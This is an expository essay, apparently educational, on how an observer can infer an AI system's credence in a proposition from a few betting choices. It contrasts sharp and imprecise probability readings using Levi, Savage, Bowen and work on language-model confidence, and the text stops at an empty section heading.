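# Unknown or imprecise? Two ways to read an AI's credence from sparse choices

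## What a few choices reveal about an AI's credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Since the 1920s, philosophers, economists and statisticians have tried to infer people's credences from their choices and bets, and an observer can apply the same methods to an AI system that chooses among options. Usually the observer sees only a handful of choices, which rule out some credences but leave a range of others possible. That range may reflect only the observer's limited knowledge, or it may reflect something about the system's beliefs.

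### Credence, utility and the betting method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard view, on which a single probability function represents an agent's whole state of belief. The function must give every proposition the agent has beliefs about a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for a proposition that cannot be true and 1 for one that cannot be false. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. So an agent with credence 0.3 in a hypothesis H must have credence 0.7 in its negation. A belief state represented by exactly one probability function is a sharp credence.

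An agent's choices depend on both its credences and how much it values each outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If your credence in rain is x, the expected payoff is x times £1 plus (1 − x) times nothing, or £x, which suggests the bet is worth £x to you. Conversely, if the most you would pay for the bet is 30p, your credence in rain is 0.3.

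*The Material Theory of Induction* describes how subjective Bayesians, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, use this betting method to defend the rules just given: an agent whose bets violate those rules will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. The statistician L. J. Savage took the method further by laying down axioms for choices among options. As Suppes explains in *The Measurement of Belief*, choices that satisfy all of these axioms generate both a probability distribution and a utility function. That result applies to a very rich body of choices, far more than the two or three an observer may have seen an AI make.

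In the same textbook, the chapter *Probabilism* favours the view that having a certain degree of belief is, at least in part, being disposed to make certain choices. It finds the idea that strength of belief is the intensity of a feeling unpromising, because it is hard to see why a feeling should guide choices or respond to evidence in the way decision theory requires. Interpretationism goes further than the dispositional view and holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as roughly rational. For an interpretationist, an AI's having a belief amounts to that belief fitting best into an overall account of its conduct, so an observer who finds the best account has found what the AI believes, not just evidence about a hidden belief.

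An interpreter can infer a belief from behaviour only after assuming or working out what the agent wants. Roush (2017) gives the example of a person who buys a lottery ticket every week. If you assume he buys it to win money, you might conclude that he foolishly thinks he has a good chance of winning. But perhaps he knows the odds and wants something else from it.

### Two bets on H

Suppose an interpreter offers an AI a series of bets on H. Each bet wins r points if H is true and loses 1 point if H is false. The AI may decline, in which case its score stays where it is. Suppose too that the AI's utility equals its points, so that a gain of four points is exactly four times as good as a gain of one. Write p for its credence in H. Accepting the bet then has an expected utility of

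p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1,

and declining has an expected utility of 0. A sharp agent therefore accepts when p is at least 1/(r + 1). (When p equals that value the two options tie, and it does no harm to assume that the agent accepts.)

The AI accepts at r = 4, so its credence, if sharp, is at least 1/5. It declines at r = 2, so that credence is below 1/3. Every sharp credence from 0.20 to about 0.33 fits both choices. The candidate set is the set of sharp probability functions that fit the interpreter's data, which here are those that give H a value in that range.

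The choices do not yet support describing the AI's state of mind as "20 to 33 per cent confident" in H. For one thing, the width of the interval depends on which odds the interpreter picked. If the offers had been r = 9 and r = 1, a sharp AI with a credence of 0.25 would have accepted the first and declined the second. The candidate set would then have run from 0.10 to 0.50, though the AI would have been no less sure of its view. A further bet at r = 3, where the threshold is 0.25, would cut the original interval in two without any change in what the AI believes.

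The interval also rests on assumptions that the two choices do not test. One concerns utility. If losing a point matters twice as much to the AI as winning one, the threshold for accepting becomes 2/(r + 2), and the same choices fit credences from 1/3 to 1/2. Another assumption is that the AI's credence is sharp. The interpreter got the figures 0.20 and 0.33 by asking which sharp agents would choose this way, so the figures are not evidence for or against sharpness.

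There are three ways to read the result. The AI may have one sharp credence between 0.20 and 0.33, and the interpreter doesn't know which. Or the AI's own belief state may be imprecise, so that only a set of probability functions (its credal set) can represent it. Or several sharp functions may fit all the facts about the AI, including facts no interpreter will ever collect, and nothing makes any one of them the AI's credence.

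### Levi's distinction and Good's black box

The philosopher Isaac Levi drew the clearest line between the first two of these. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), he complained that his colleagues used sets of probability functions for two different purposes without noticing when they switched. His main target was the strict Bayesian, who holds that a rational agent is committed to exactly one probability function for calculating expected utilities in any given context. Strict Bayesians readily admit that our methods of measuring belief are crude. We should not expect more precision here than in physics, Levi remarks, and nobody concludes that a quantity has no exact value because the instrument measuring it is imperfect. When a strict Bayesian writes down a set of functions, each member is a rival hypothesis about the one function the agent really has. Levi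 calls this the black-box reading of the set.

On the permissibility reading, which he favours, the agent may use any function in the set to work out expected utilities. The set then represents the belief state itself, rather than being a list of guesses at something else, and an observer with perfect instruments would still find a set.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares two sources of imprecision to weighing a marble and weighing a cloud. A kitchen scale gives an imprecise reading of the marble's mass, which we may suppose is exact. Even perfect equipment would leave some imprecision in weighing the cloud, because it has no exact boundary and so no exact mass. Strict Bayesians think credences are exact, like the marble's mass. Lyon adds that both sources of imprecision can occur together, since an agent, or someone observing it, may also have a poor view of a credence that is itself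 inexact.

Suppose the AI's credence is imprecise and it follows a cautious rule, accepting a bet only if the bet is favourable under every function in its credal set. A credal set running from 0.25 to 0.90 would produce the same choices on the two bets in the example, because every value in it clears the threshold at r = 4 and some fall short at r = 2. So even an interpreter who has established that the AI's credence is imprecise cannot assume that the candidate set is the credal set.

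Levi took the phrase "black box" from the statistician I. J. Good. (In machine learning, the phrase usually means a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret, which is a related but different idea.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, the version usually credited to Good places a box at the core of your epistemic state. The box contains a precise numerical probability function that you cannot see. You know it only through the box's outputs, which Good called discernments, such as "X is more likely than Y". On the first reading of the AI's choices, accepting at r = 4 and declining at r = 2 are two outputs of such a box, and the interpreter tries to infer the number inside.

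It is less clear whether Good himself believed in the number inside the box. The Encyclopedia notes that he may have meant the precise function only as a device for calculation, and his own work gives this reading some support. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good 1950) describes probability as "the logic (rather than the psychology) of degrees of belief", and Good's *Subject Index* (2002) to his publications gives "black box" as another name for the abstract theory. On that picture, the box is the probability calculus and need not be anybody's mind. A person feeds in judgments, such as that one event is more likely than another, and the calculus returns further judgments that follow from them. Levi's version of the metaphor is still the useful one here, but it would be a mistake to cite Good in support of the claim that every agent has a hidden sharp credence.

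Levi insisted on the distinction because he thought strict Bayesians had misunderstood their critics. The critics had objected that assigning an exact probability is arbitrary when the evidence does not support one. According to Levi, strict Bayesians took this as an admission that people do not know their own credences, and replied that of course they don't. But refusing to settle on a number, he argued, "may derive from a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant any number. An agent with perfect self-knowledge and unlimited computing power could make that judgment, and Levi held that in some situations it should.

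He also argued that the difference shows up in choices, using Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty others, which are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between $100 if the next ball is red and $100 if it is black. Then, as a separate problem, you choose between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people prefer red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second, but no sharp credence yields both preferences. Preferring red to black takes a higher credence in red than in black. In the second problem yellow pays either way, so preferring black-or-yellow takes a higher credence in black than in red. If these people were merely unsure of their own sharp credence, some function in the set would have to produce both preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and none does. Levi's agent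 treats every credence in black from 0 to 2/3 as permissible. It may choose red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second because it doesn't have to use the same function in both.

Levi's vocabulary can confuse readers of more recent work. He says "imprecise" when a belief state is sharp but poorly measured, and "indeterminate" when the state itself is not sharp. Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, still makes this distinction. But since Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the usual name for theories of the second kind of state has been "imprecise probability", so an imprecise credence in the current sense is what Levi calls indeterminate.

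Levi mentions the third reading only in a footnote at this point in his paper. He says one can treat an agent *as if* it had a single unknown function in the box without asserting that there is any fact about which function is correct. He sets this view aside because it has the same consequences for decision making as the ordinary black-box reading. That was reasonable for his purposes, since he was arguing about how agents ought to choose, but someone who wants to know what an AI believes can't set the view aside for that reason.

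### What depends on the reading

The interpreter might next offer the bet at r = 3 and, separately, its mirror image, which wins 1 point if H is false and loses 3 if H is true. For a sharp agent, the two bets have equal and opposite expected utilities, so it will accept at least one. With a credence of 0.30 it bets on H, and with 0.22 it bets against. If the AI's credal set includes values on both sides of 0.25, it declines both bets under the cautious rule. Levi's own rule requires only that an option be E-admissible, meaning that it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set, so the AI could accept either bet or neither. The predictions of an imprecise credence therefore depend on the decision rule paired with it, and an interpreter who sees the AI take one side at r = 3 has not yet refuted imprecision. The no-fact reading, if Levi is right about it, makes the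 same predictions as a sharp credence.

The readings also differ on whether the AI has a view about how likely H is compared with other propositions. Take the proposition that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which has a probability of exactly 0.25. If the AI has a sharp credence between 0.20 and 0.33, it regards H as more likely than two heads, less likely, or exactly as likely, and the interpreter has yet to find out which. If its credence is imprecise and straddles 0.25, the AI has no view for the interpreter to discover, since it neither ranks one above the other nor regards them as equally likely. If several sharp functions fit all the facts, some putting H above two heads and some below, then whether the AI ranks H higher depends on which function the interpreter picks. On the supervaluationist version of this reading, which counts a claim as true only if it holds on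 every function that fits, it is neither true nor false that the AI ranks H higher.

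## The first reading: a sharp credence that the interpreter does not know

On the black-box reading, the AI has exactly one credence in H, and the interpreter can narrow the range of candidates by asking better questions.

### Choices as instruments

This attitude goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which infers the strength of a person's beliefs from their preferences. Bradley argues in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that the essay's central theorem solves a measurement problem, and that its proof applies Hölder's theory of measurement to belief. On this view, choices measure the strength of beliefs with limited precision.

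Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to infer which of two events people find more probable from how they act, because their answers to a direct question might have nothing to do with their behaviour. Suppose someone has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox and is about to open them. You offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, and you promise to swap both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If they pick the brown egg, they think it more likely to be good.

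Both eggs carry the same prize, so the guess doesn't depend on how much the person values a dollar, as long as they prefer a dollar to nothing. The bets on H lack this advantage, since doubling the weight of a lost point moved the whole interval. An interpreter could fix this by letting the AI choose between one point if H is true and one point if two coin tosses both land heads. A sharp AI that picks H has a credence of at least 0.25 in H, however heavily it weighs losses.

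Finer comparisons give tighter bounds. Savage imagines dividing all the possibilities into n parts of almost equal probability, like tickets in a lottery. The interpreter finds the largest number of tickets, k, that the person considers no more probable than the event. Savage proves that the event's probability then lies between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. That interval is three percentage points wide with 100 tickets and 0.3 points wide with 1,000. Any finite number of comparisons leaves an interval, and k/n settles on a single number only as n grows without limit. Suppes gives axioms for inexact measurement that stop short of the limit and yield a pair of bounds. On the black-box reading, such bounds are the ends of an error interval around one number.

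### Predicting from the candidate set

If every function in the candidate set is a hypothesis, the interpreter can spread probability over the hypotheses and predict what the AI will do next. Suppose the interpreter considers every credence from 1/5 to 1/3 equally likely. A sharp AI accepts the bet at r = 3 if its credence is at least 1/4, so the probability that it accepts is the share of the interval lying above 1/4:

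(1/3 − 1/4) / (1/3 − 1/5) = 0.625.

This number measures the interpreter's ignorance, because the AI's credence already settles whether it will accept or decline. If someone made the AI the same offer ten times, and it learned nothing in between, then on the black-box reading it would either accept all ten (with probability 0.625) or decline all ten (with probability 0.375). An AI that instead chose at random each time, accepting independently with probability 0.625, would accept all ten less than 1 per cent of the time.

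The figure also depends on how the interpreter spreads the probability. The AI's credence determines the smallest r at which it will accept, and the two observed choices put that value between 2 and 4. An interpreter who treats all values in that range as equally likely gets a probability of 0.5 that the AI will accept at r = 3. Both interpreters have seen the same two choices, and both can claim to favour no candidate over another. Savage remarks that the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence treats alike, is less simple than it first appears.

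The average of the first interpreter's distribution is 4/15, or about 0.27. Reporting this as the AI's credence would be a mistake, because someone who predicted from the average alone would conclude that the AI is certain to accept at r = 3. The average may also not be a candidate, since, as Levi observes, the black-box reading does not require the set of candidates to include the values between its members. If the interpreter learned that the AI had taken its credence from one of two forecasts, 0.21 and 0.32, those would be the only candidates left.

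The AI's choices also depend on what it wants. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, warns economists that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, note that theorists who propose ways of recovering subjective probabilities stress the strong auxiliary assumptions involved. A careful interpreter therefore considers hypotheses that each pair a credence function with a utility function. If lost points count double, an even spread over the resulting range, 1/3 to 1/2, gives a probability of 0.6 that the AI accepts at r = 3. The two assumptions about utility give nearly the same prediction for the next bet but quite different credences in H. So an interpreter might predict the AI's bets rather well and still be wrong about what it believes.

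### One function for every choice

The central commitment of the black-box reading is that one function must guide all of the AI's choices while its evidence stays the same. The interpreter may treat both 0.22 and 0.30 as possible values of the AI's credence, but the AI may not bet with 0.30 on one occasion and 0.22 on the next. Levi applies this to an agent who doesn't know which function is in its own box. The agent knows that the box holds a single function, so if it estimates that function, it should use the same estimate in both of Ellsberg's problems. A strict Bayesian must therefore say that people who choose red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second are making a mistake. Experiments that fit a single number to a language model's behaviour start from the same commitment.

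A few more choices could leave the candidate set empty. Suppose the AI accepts at r = 3, which requires a credence of at least 0.25, and then declines the more generous bet at r = 3.5, which requires a credence below about 0.22. No sharp credence fits both choices. To keep the reading, the interpreter has to say that the AI learned something between the bets, that its utilities changed, or that one of the choices was a mistake. Any of these could be true, but an interpreter who uses such an explanation for every conflicting choice is no longer testing the reading.

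### When the AI does not know its own credence

The interpreter's ignorance of the AI's credence is easy to confuse with the AI's own ignorance of it. Levi allows that an agent may not know its own state of belief, whether that state is sharp or not. Poor memory, limited computing power or a lack of self-awareness can stop it from identifying that state. If the AI reports that it doesn't know how confident it is in H, we can't tell from the report alone whether it has a sharp credence it can't access or an imprecise one.

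Savage was less willing to separate agents from their credences. On his view, strictly interpreted, "no probability is unknown to the person concerned", or at least the person can discover it only by questioning himself. But he conceded that his postulates imply he could work out, to any degree of accuracy, his own probability that the next president will be a Democrat, when he plainly could do so only roughly.

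Savage reports an objection from Max Woodbury to describing such an agent as having probabilities about its own probabilities. Suppose the AI thinks its credence in H is equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.32. It can simply bet with the average, 0.27, so the second layer of probabilities has only produced another sharp credence. (According to Levi, Good saw nothing wrong with averaging in this way.) Woodbury's objection doesn't affect the interpreter's distribution, because the interpreter is guessing at the AI's credence and might reach an average guess of 0.27 while knowing that H is false.

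### Credences in language models

Manski's remedy for ambiguous choices is to ask people directly for their probabilities. Researchers often do something similar with language models, and describe a model as, say, 75 per cent confident in a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such statements mean and whether we should believe them.

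These researchers use three main techniques. They ask the model to state its confidence, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probability it gives to an answer such as "True". The last technique is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

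Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. The statements look like descriptions of a model's state, and researchers support them with measurements. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about many things besides the next token, so the statements can't just be shorthand for next-token probabilities. Many researchers also want more than useful, well-calibrated numbers (where, for instance, 80 per cent of the claims given 80 per cent are true). They want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they point out that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

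That argument establishes only what researchers intend, and they could all be mistaken. Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They mean real internal states that help to explain behaviour, of the same kind as human credences but realised in a computer. They set aside models' own reports as evidence, because models learn to mimic human language by mechanisms unlike those behind human speech. They find an inference to the best explanation more promising. Perhaps a model can navigate a simulated environment because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Researchers have also trained small networks, known as probes, to predict better than chance from a model's internal activity whether a statement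 is true. That suggests the model carries information about truth, but the information might not take the form of beliefs, and if it does, the beliefs might not come in degrees.

The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the three techniques may fail to detect them. A stated confidence is randomly sampled, so the same model might have given a different figure. Counting repeated answers reduces that problem but creates others, because the frequencies depend on settings the user chooses. One is temperature, which controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25. At temperature 0.5 the same model gives "Yes" 0.90, and at temperature 2 about 0.63. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training and sampling from the full range of tokens.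 Even then, they say, we lack an account of why a model's credences should be reflected in how often it gives each answer.

Reading the token probabilities directly doesn't help much, because credences are in propositions, not tokens. The probability of "Yes" leaves out answers like "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant words like "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to 1. Dividing by the combined total for yes and no solves that, but it ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. There is no obvious way to turn a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" and a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into one credence. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

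This scepticism suits the black-box reading. The AI could have a credence of 0.27 in H and still say "40 per cent", so an inaccurate or unstable report doesn't refute a sharp credence. Bets only partly avoid the problem of unreliable reports, because a language model's "accept" or "decline" is produced by the same random sampling. If it accepts at r = 3 in 625 trials out of 1,000, that frequency is a fact about the model and its settings, unlike the interpreter's 0.625. Keeling and Street also assume that a credence, if a model has one, pairs a proposition with a single number. Their arguments show how a sharp credence might stay hidden, but they don't support the assumption that a hidden credence would be sharp.

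### What makes one number the right one

So far the interpreter has assumed that the AI has a precise credence. Suppose no bet the AI has been offered distinguishes a credence of 0.27 from one of 0.28. What would make it true that its credence is 0.27 rather than 0.28?

The physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine of operationism holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. If that were right, a credence could be no more exact than the bets on record, and there would be no hidden number. *The Material Theory of Induction* rejects operationism, arguing that concepts are not synonymous with the operations that measure them. A realist about sharp credences can build on this by saying that an AI can have a credence before anyone offers it the right bet, just as a marble has a mass before anyone weighs it. On this view, there is some r at which the AI would switch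 from declining to accepting. If it would switch at r = 2.7, its credence is 1/3.7, or about 0.27, whether or not anyone makes the offer. The realist may add that some internal state explains why it switches there.

This is a good reply to operationism, but it assumes that the AI has a definite switching point. Its choices might instead vary erratically with the wording of the offer between r = 2.5 and r = 2.9. The realist would then have to say that the AI still has an exact credence, and the choices themselves would give little support to that claim. The realist has a much better case if the switching point stays the same across different wordings and agrees with the AI's choices among lottery tickets, because one number would then explain a pattern that would otherwise be a coincidence.

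Savage's theorem can't establish that the AI has a sharp credence, because it yields a unique probability function only for someone who ranks every pair of events as more, less or equally probable. An AI that has no view about whether H is more likely than two heads doesn't meet that condition. The proof therefore assumes what is in dispute between the black-box reading and its rivals.

Both founders of the measurement tradition also gave reasons for caution about comparing credences with physical quantities. Savage thought we can't excuse inexactness in his theory as we would in physics, because he meant the theory as a code of consistency for the person using it, not as a system of predictions. Ramsey, in the 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, stopped reading subjective probability psychologically and instead treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise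 expected utility.

A strict Bayesian can retreat to the claim that the AI ought to have a sharp credence, whether or not it has one. Levi describes this position, and the philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended sharp credences as a matter of what rationality allows. But this claim is much less useful to the interpreter, because every function in the candidate set could then be false as a description of what the AI believes now.

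## The second reading: an imprecise credence in the AI itself

On the permissibility reading, an AI can have a definite state of belief about H that no single probability function describes. Suppose two equally reliable sources give H probabilities of 0.25 and 0.90, and the AI has no evidence favouring either source. A sharp AI has to settle on one number. If it averages the two to get 0.575, it regards H as more likely than heads on a fair coin, even though the forecasts disagree about that. An AI with an imprecise credence can leave that comparison open. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls such an agent undecided rather than indifferent.

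A single number can also hide differences in evidence. A sharp agent may give heads a credence of 0.5 both for a coin that landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for an untossed coin of unknown bias. An imprecise agent can have exactly 0.5 for the first coin and a spread of values for the second. Defenders of sharp credences reply that the difference shows up in how far each credence would move after one more toss. The permissibility reading assumes only that an AI can be in the imprecise state, not that rationality ever requires it.

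### What a credal set contains

The lower probability of H is the smallest value that any function in an agent's credal set gives to H, and the upper probability is the largest. Suppose these are 0.25 and 0.90 for the AI with two forecasts. Each function's values for H and not-H sum to 1, so the lower probability of not-H is 0.10 and its upper probability is 0.75.

These bounds leave out a lot, including how the probabilities of different outcomes are related. With a coin of unknown bias, as the Encyclopedia points out, the probabilities of heads and tails may both range from 0 to 1. But any probability function that gives heads 0.7 gives tails 0.3, and every function makes one head at least as likely as two heads in a row. An agent can be certain of these relations without having a precise probability for heads.

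Levi also requires the set to be convex, meaning that if two functions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. If the AI counts 0.25 and 0.90 as permissible, it must then also count their midpoint, 0.575. This requirement is controversial because averaging two functions can make propositions dependent even when both functions treat them as independent. Suppose one function gives propositions X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat them as independent. The equal average gives each proposition 1/2 but gives their conjunction 5/18, when independence would require 1/4.

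### From beliefs to bets

An imprecise AI's choices depend on its decision rule as well as its credal set. Under the cautious rule, it accepts a bet only if every function in the set favours it, so for a bet on H only the function that gives H the lowest value matters. If the AI accepts ties, as before, it accepts the bet at r when its lower probability for H is at least 1/(r + 1).

An AI that follows this rule will never accept a combination of bets that loses whatever happens. Every function in the set gives each accepted bet an expected value of at least zero, so it gives the whole combination at least zero, which would be impossible if the combination lost in every case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a result of this kind in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

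Levi starts from a weaker requirement, that a rational agent choose an E-admissible option, meaning one that is best on at least one function in the set. If several options pass, the agent may apply a second test, such as comparing their worst outcomes. In the running example, the worst outcome of betting is losing a point and the worst outcome of declining is no change. So an AI that adds this test will decline whenever declining is E-admissible, and except in ties it will behave exactly as the cautious rule requires.

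Two other rules are common. Maximality excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. Worst-case maximisation (Γ-maximin) scores each option by its lowest expected utility on any function in the set and picks the option with the highest score.

An example from Schervish and colleagues separates these rules. Suppose the AI's credal set for H runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and it can choose a point if H is true, a point if H is false, or 0.4 points for certain. Worst-case maximisation selects the certain 0.4, because each bet has an expected value of 0.25 on some probability function in the set. E-admissibility rules out the 0.4, because on every function at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more. Maximality permits all three options, because no option is worth more than another on every function. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty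 using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares these rules with several others, including best-case maximisation, which scores each option by its highest expected utility.

### Rereading the two bets

When the AI's only alternative to betting is to decline, some of these rules coincide. The two observed choices then have three possible meanings.

| Rule the AI follows | Accepting at r = 4 implies | Declining at r = 2 implies | A credal set that fits |
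|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule, or worst-case maximisation | Lower probability at least 0.20 | Lower probability below 1/3 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Best-case maximisation | Upper probability at least 0.20 | Upper probability below 1/3 | 0 to 0.30 |
| E-admissibility alone, or maximality | Upper probability at least 0.20 | Lower probability at most 1/3 | 0 to 1 |

Under the cautious rule, the choices place the lower probability between 0.20 and about 0.33. They don't limit the upper probability, except that it can't be below the lower one, so it could be 0.30 or even 1. To learn more, the interpreter has to offer bets against H. If the AI accepts a bet that wins 4 points if H is false and loses 1 if H is true, every function in its set assigns not-H at least 0.20, so the upper probability of H is at most 0.80.

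The interpreter learns much less under E-admissibility. Accepting at r = 4 requires only one function in the credal set that gives H at least 0.20, and declining at r = 2 requires only one that gives H no more than 1/3. Even the whole interval from 0 to 1 fits, but that hypothesis is nearly useless because it allows the AI to accept or decline any bet on H at any odds. If the credal set is convex, at least one of its values must lie between 0.20 and 1/3. Without convexity, a set containing only the values 0.05 and 0.95 also fits both choices, although it shares no value with the candidate set.

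The candidate set is therefore a poor guide to the AI's credal set, which may be wider, narrower or somewhere else entirely.

An interpreter who concludes that the AI's credence is imprecise must still work out which set represents it. Levi accepts that the black-box metaphor applies here too, since a box may contain a set of permissible functions and its contents may be unknown. Suppose the interpreter has narrowed the possibilities to a set from 0.22 to 0.40 and a set from 0.30 to 0.80, and knows that the AI follows the cautious rule. At r = 3, where the threshold is 0.25, the AI declines if it has the first set and accepts if it has the second. An interpreter who merged the two into one set from 0.22 to 0.80 would confidently predict that the AI declines. This would confuse the spread within each set, which is part of the AI's belief about H, with the interpreter's uncertainty about which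 set the AI has.

### Suspended judgement as a definite state

Some critics of strict Bayesianism, including the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, tended to describe an agent without adequate evidence as making no probability judgment at all. Levi prefers to say that the agent makes an indeterminate judgment, which may be maximally indeterminate. On his description, the AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 regards H as more likely than a one-in-five chance and less likely than a 95 per cent chance, but has no view on whether H is more likely than heads on a fair coin. The AI could know all of this about itself. Further introspection then wouldn't reveal a precise credence, although new evidence about H might give it one.

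The philosopher Miriam Bowen develops a similar idea for suspended judgement in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), where she argues that suspending judgement is a determinate attitude and that imprecise credences represent it. A credence of 0.5 represents it poorly because it can commit you to firm opinions about combinations of propositions. Suppose you suspend judgement on three independent propositions and have a credence of 0.5 in each. You must then have a credence of 0.125 that all three are true and 0.875 that at least one is, when it seems reasonable to suspend judgement on both of these combinations as well.

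Bowen instead represents suspended judgement by a reasonably wide interval that begins below 0.5 and ends above it. An interval from 0.8 to 0.9 doesn't qualify, because someone with that credence is confident, though imprecisely. If your credence in each of the three propositions runs from 0.2 to 0.8, your credence that all three are true runs from 0.008 to 0.512, which still spans 0.5. With a fourth proposition the upper end falls to about 0.41, so you now lean against their all being true. This is roughly what Bowen wants, since suspending judgement on each of a great many propositions shouldn't force you to suspend judgement on whether they are all true.

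On this account, the whole set of functions represents the agent's attitude, and no single function does. Some of the functions assign H a higher probability than not-H and others assign it a lower one, so the agent determinately lacks a view about which is more likely. Bowen distinguishes this from having a sharp credence and being unsure what it is. By her test, an AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 suspends judgement on H, while an AI with a set from 0.22 to 0.40 leans against it. Under the cautious rule, both AIs would have accepted at r = 4 and declined at r = 2.

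Bowen came to this view through a puzzle about self-knowledge. Let α be the proposition that your credence in α is below 0.5. If you know that your credence is 0.3, you can see that α is true and ought to be nearly certain of it, while if you know that it is 0.8, you can see that α is false. You can't keep a sharp credence in α once you know exactly what it is. Bowen's answer is to suspend judgement, but she concedes that the puzzle returns with a new proposition about the agent's whole credal set. In that case, she says, it should be indeterminate which attitude the agent has. The puzzle therefore gives a reason to consider alternatives to sharp credences, but determinate imprecise credences don't fully resolve it.

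She also acknowledges that the mathematics can't show that a set represents a determinate attitude, because the same set could represent an indeterminate one. Her argument for the determinate version is instead about minds. If comparisons such as "A is more likely than B" are real mental representations, a mind with one for every pair of propositions would hold an implausibly large number, so we should expect gaps. An interpreter can apply this argument to an AI only with some reason to think that the AI has such representations.

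### How the state changes with evidence

A sharp agent that learns only E conditionalises, which means it replaces its credence in H with its earlier credence in H given E. According to the Encyclopedia, the standard rule for an imprecise agent is to drop every function in the set that gave E a probability of zero and conditionalise the rest.

Suppose the AI runs a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. A positive result moves a value of 0.25 for H to

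(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57,

and it moves 0.90 to about 0.97. The AI's set now runs from 0.57 to 0.97, and under the cautious rule it accepts the bet at r = 2 that it declined before. This kind of change differs from what happens when the interpreter watches another choice. A new choice eliminates hypotheses about the AI and leaves its beliefs as they were, whereas the test result gives every function in the AI's own set a new value for H.

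Conditionalising leaves credences of 0 and 1 unchanged, so a set containing every value from 0 to 1 still runs from 0 to 1 after a positive test. This problem is called belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley thought it a fair consequence of starting with no opinion, and noted that evidence can still shift sets that stop just short of 0 and 1. If a set initially runs from 0.01 to 0.99, five positive tests that are independent given the truth about H raise its lower probability to about 0.91. Bowen counts inertia as a reason not to equate suspended judgement with the full interval, since people do come to believe things on which they once suspended judgement.

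Learning can also make an imprecise credence wider, which philosophers call dilation. This case is adapted from a puzzle by Roger White that the Encyclopedia discusses. Someone who knows whether H is true paints over a fair coin so that the AI can't tell which side is heads. She then writes whichever of "H" and "not-H" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Before she tosses the coin, every function in the AI's set gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. The coin lands with "H" facing up.

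The AI now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if H is true. For a function that gives H the value p, the prior probability of heads with "H" facing up was 0.5p, and that of tails with "H" facing up was 0.5(1 − p). These add up to 0.5, so the function's new value for heads is 0.5p / 0.5, or p. If the AI's credal set for H runs from 0.25 to 0.90, its credence in heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to that same interval. If "not-H" had come up, the interval would have been 0.10 to 0.75.

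This can lose the AI points. Suppose someone offers it two separate bets, one on heads and one on tails, each of which wins 1.5 points or loses 1. The threshold for accepting each bet is 0.4. Before seeing the coin, the AI accepts both and is certain to gain half a point. After seeing it, the AI follows the cautious rule and declines both, whichever statement is facing up. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for a sharp agent, but this result can fail for imprecise agents because of dilation.

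White thinks dilation reveals a defect in the theory. In his version the agent knows nothing about H, so its credence in heads will spread from 0 to 1 whichever statement comes up. He argues that since the agent can foresee this, it should already have that credence. One reply is that each function updates as it should. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.25 in H would also change its credence in heads, to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the statement, and those average 0.5. Another reply is that the two later states differ even when their intervals are the same. In one, every function treats heads as true exactly when H is, and in the other, every function treats them as incompatible. The interval for heads alone doesn't show this difference.

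These replies explain why the interval widens, but they don't recover the lost half-point. Dilation also makes an imprecise credence harder to interpret. Here the AI's interval has grown even though the AI has gained evidence, so the width of the interval is not a reliable measure of how little evidence the AI has.

### The edges of the set

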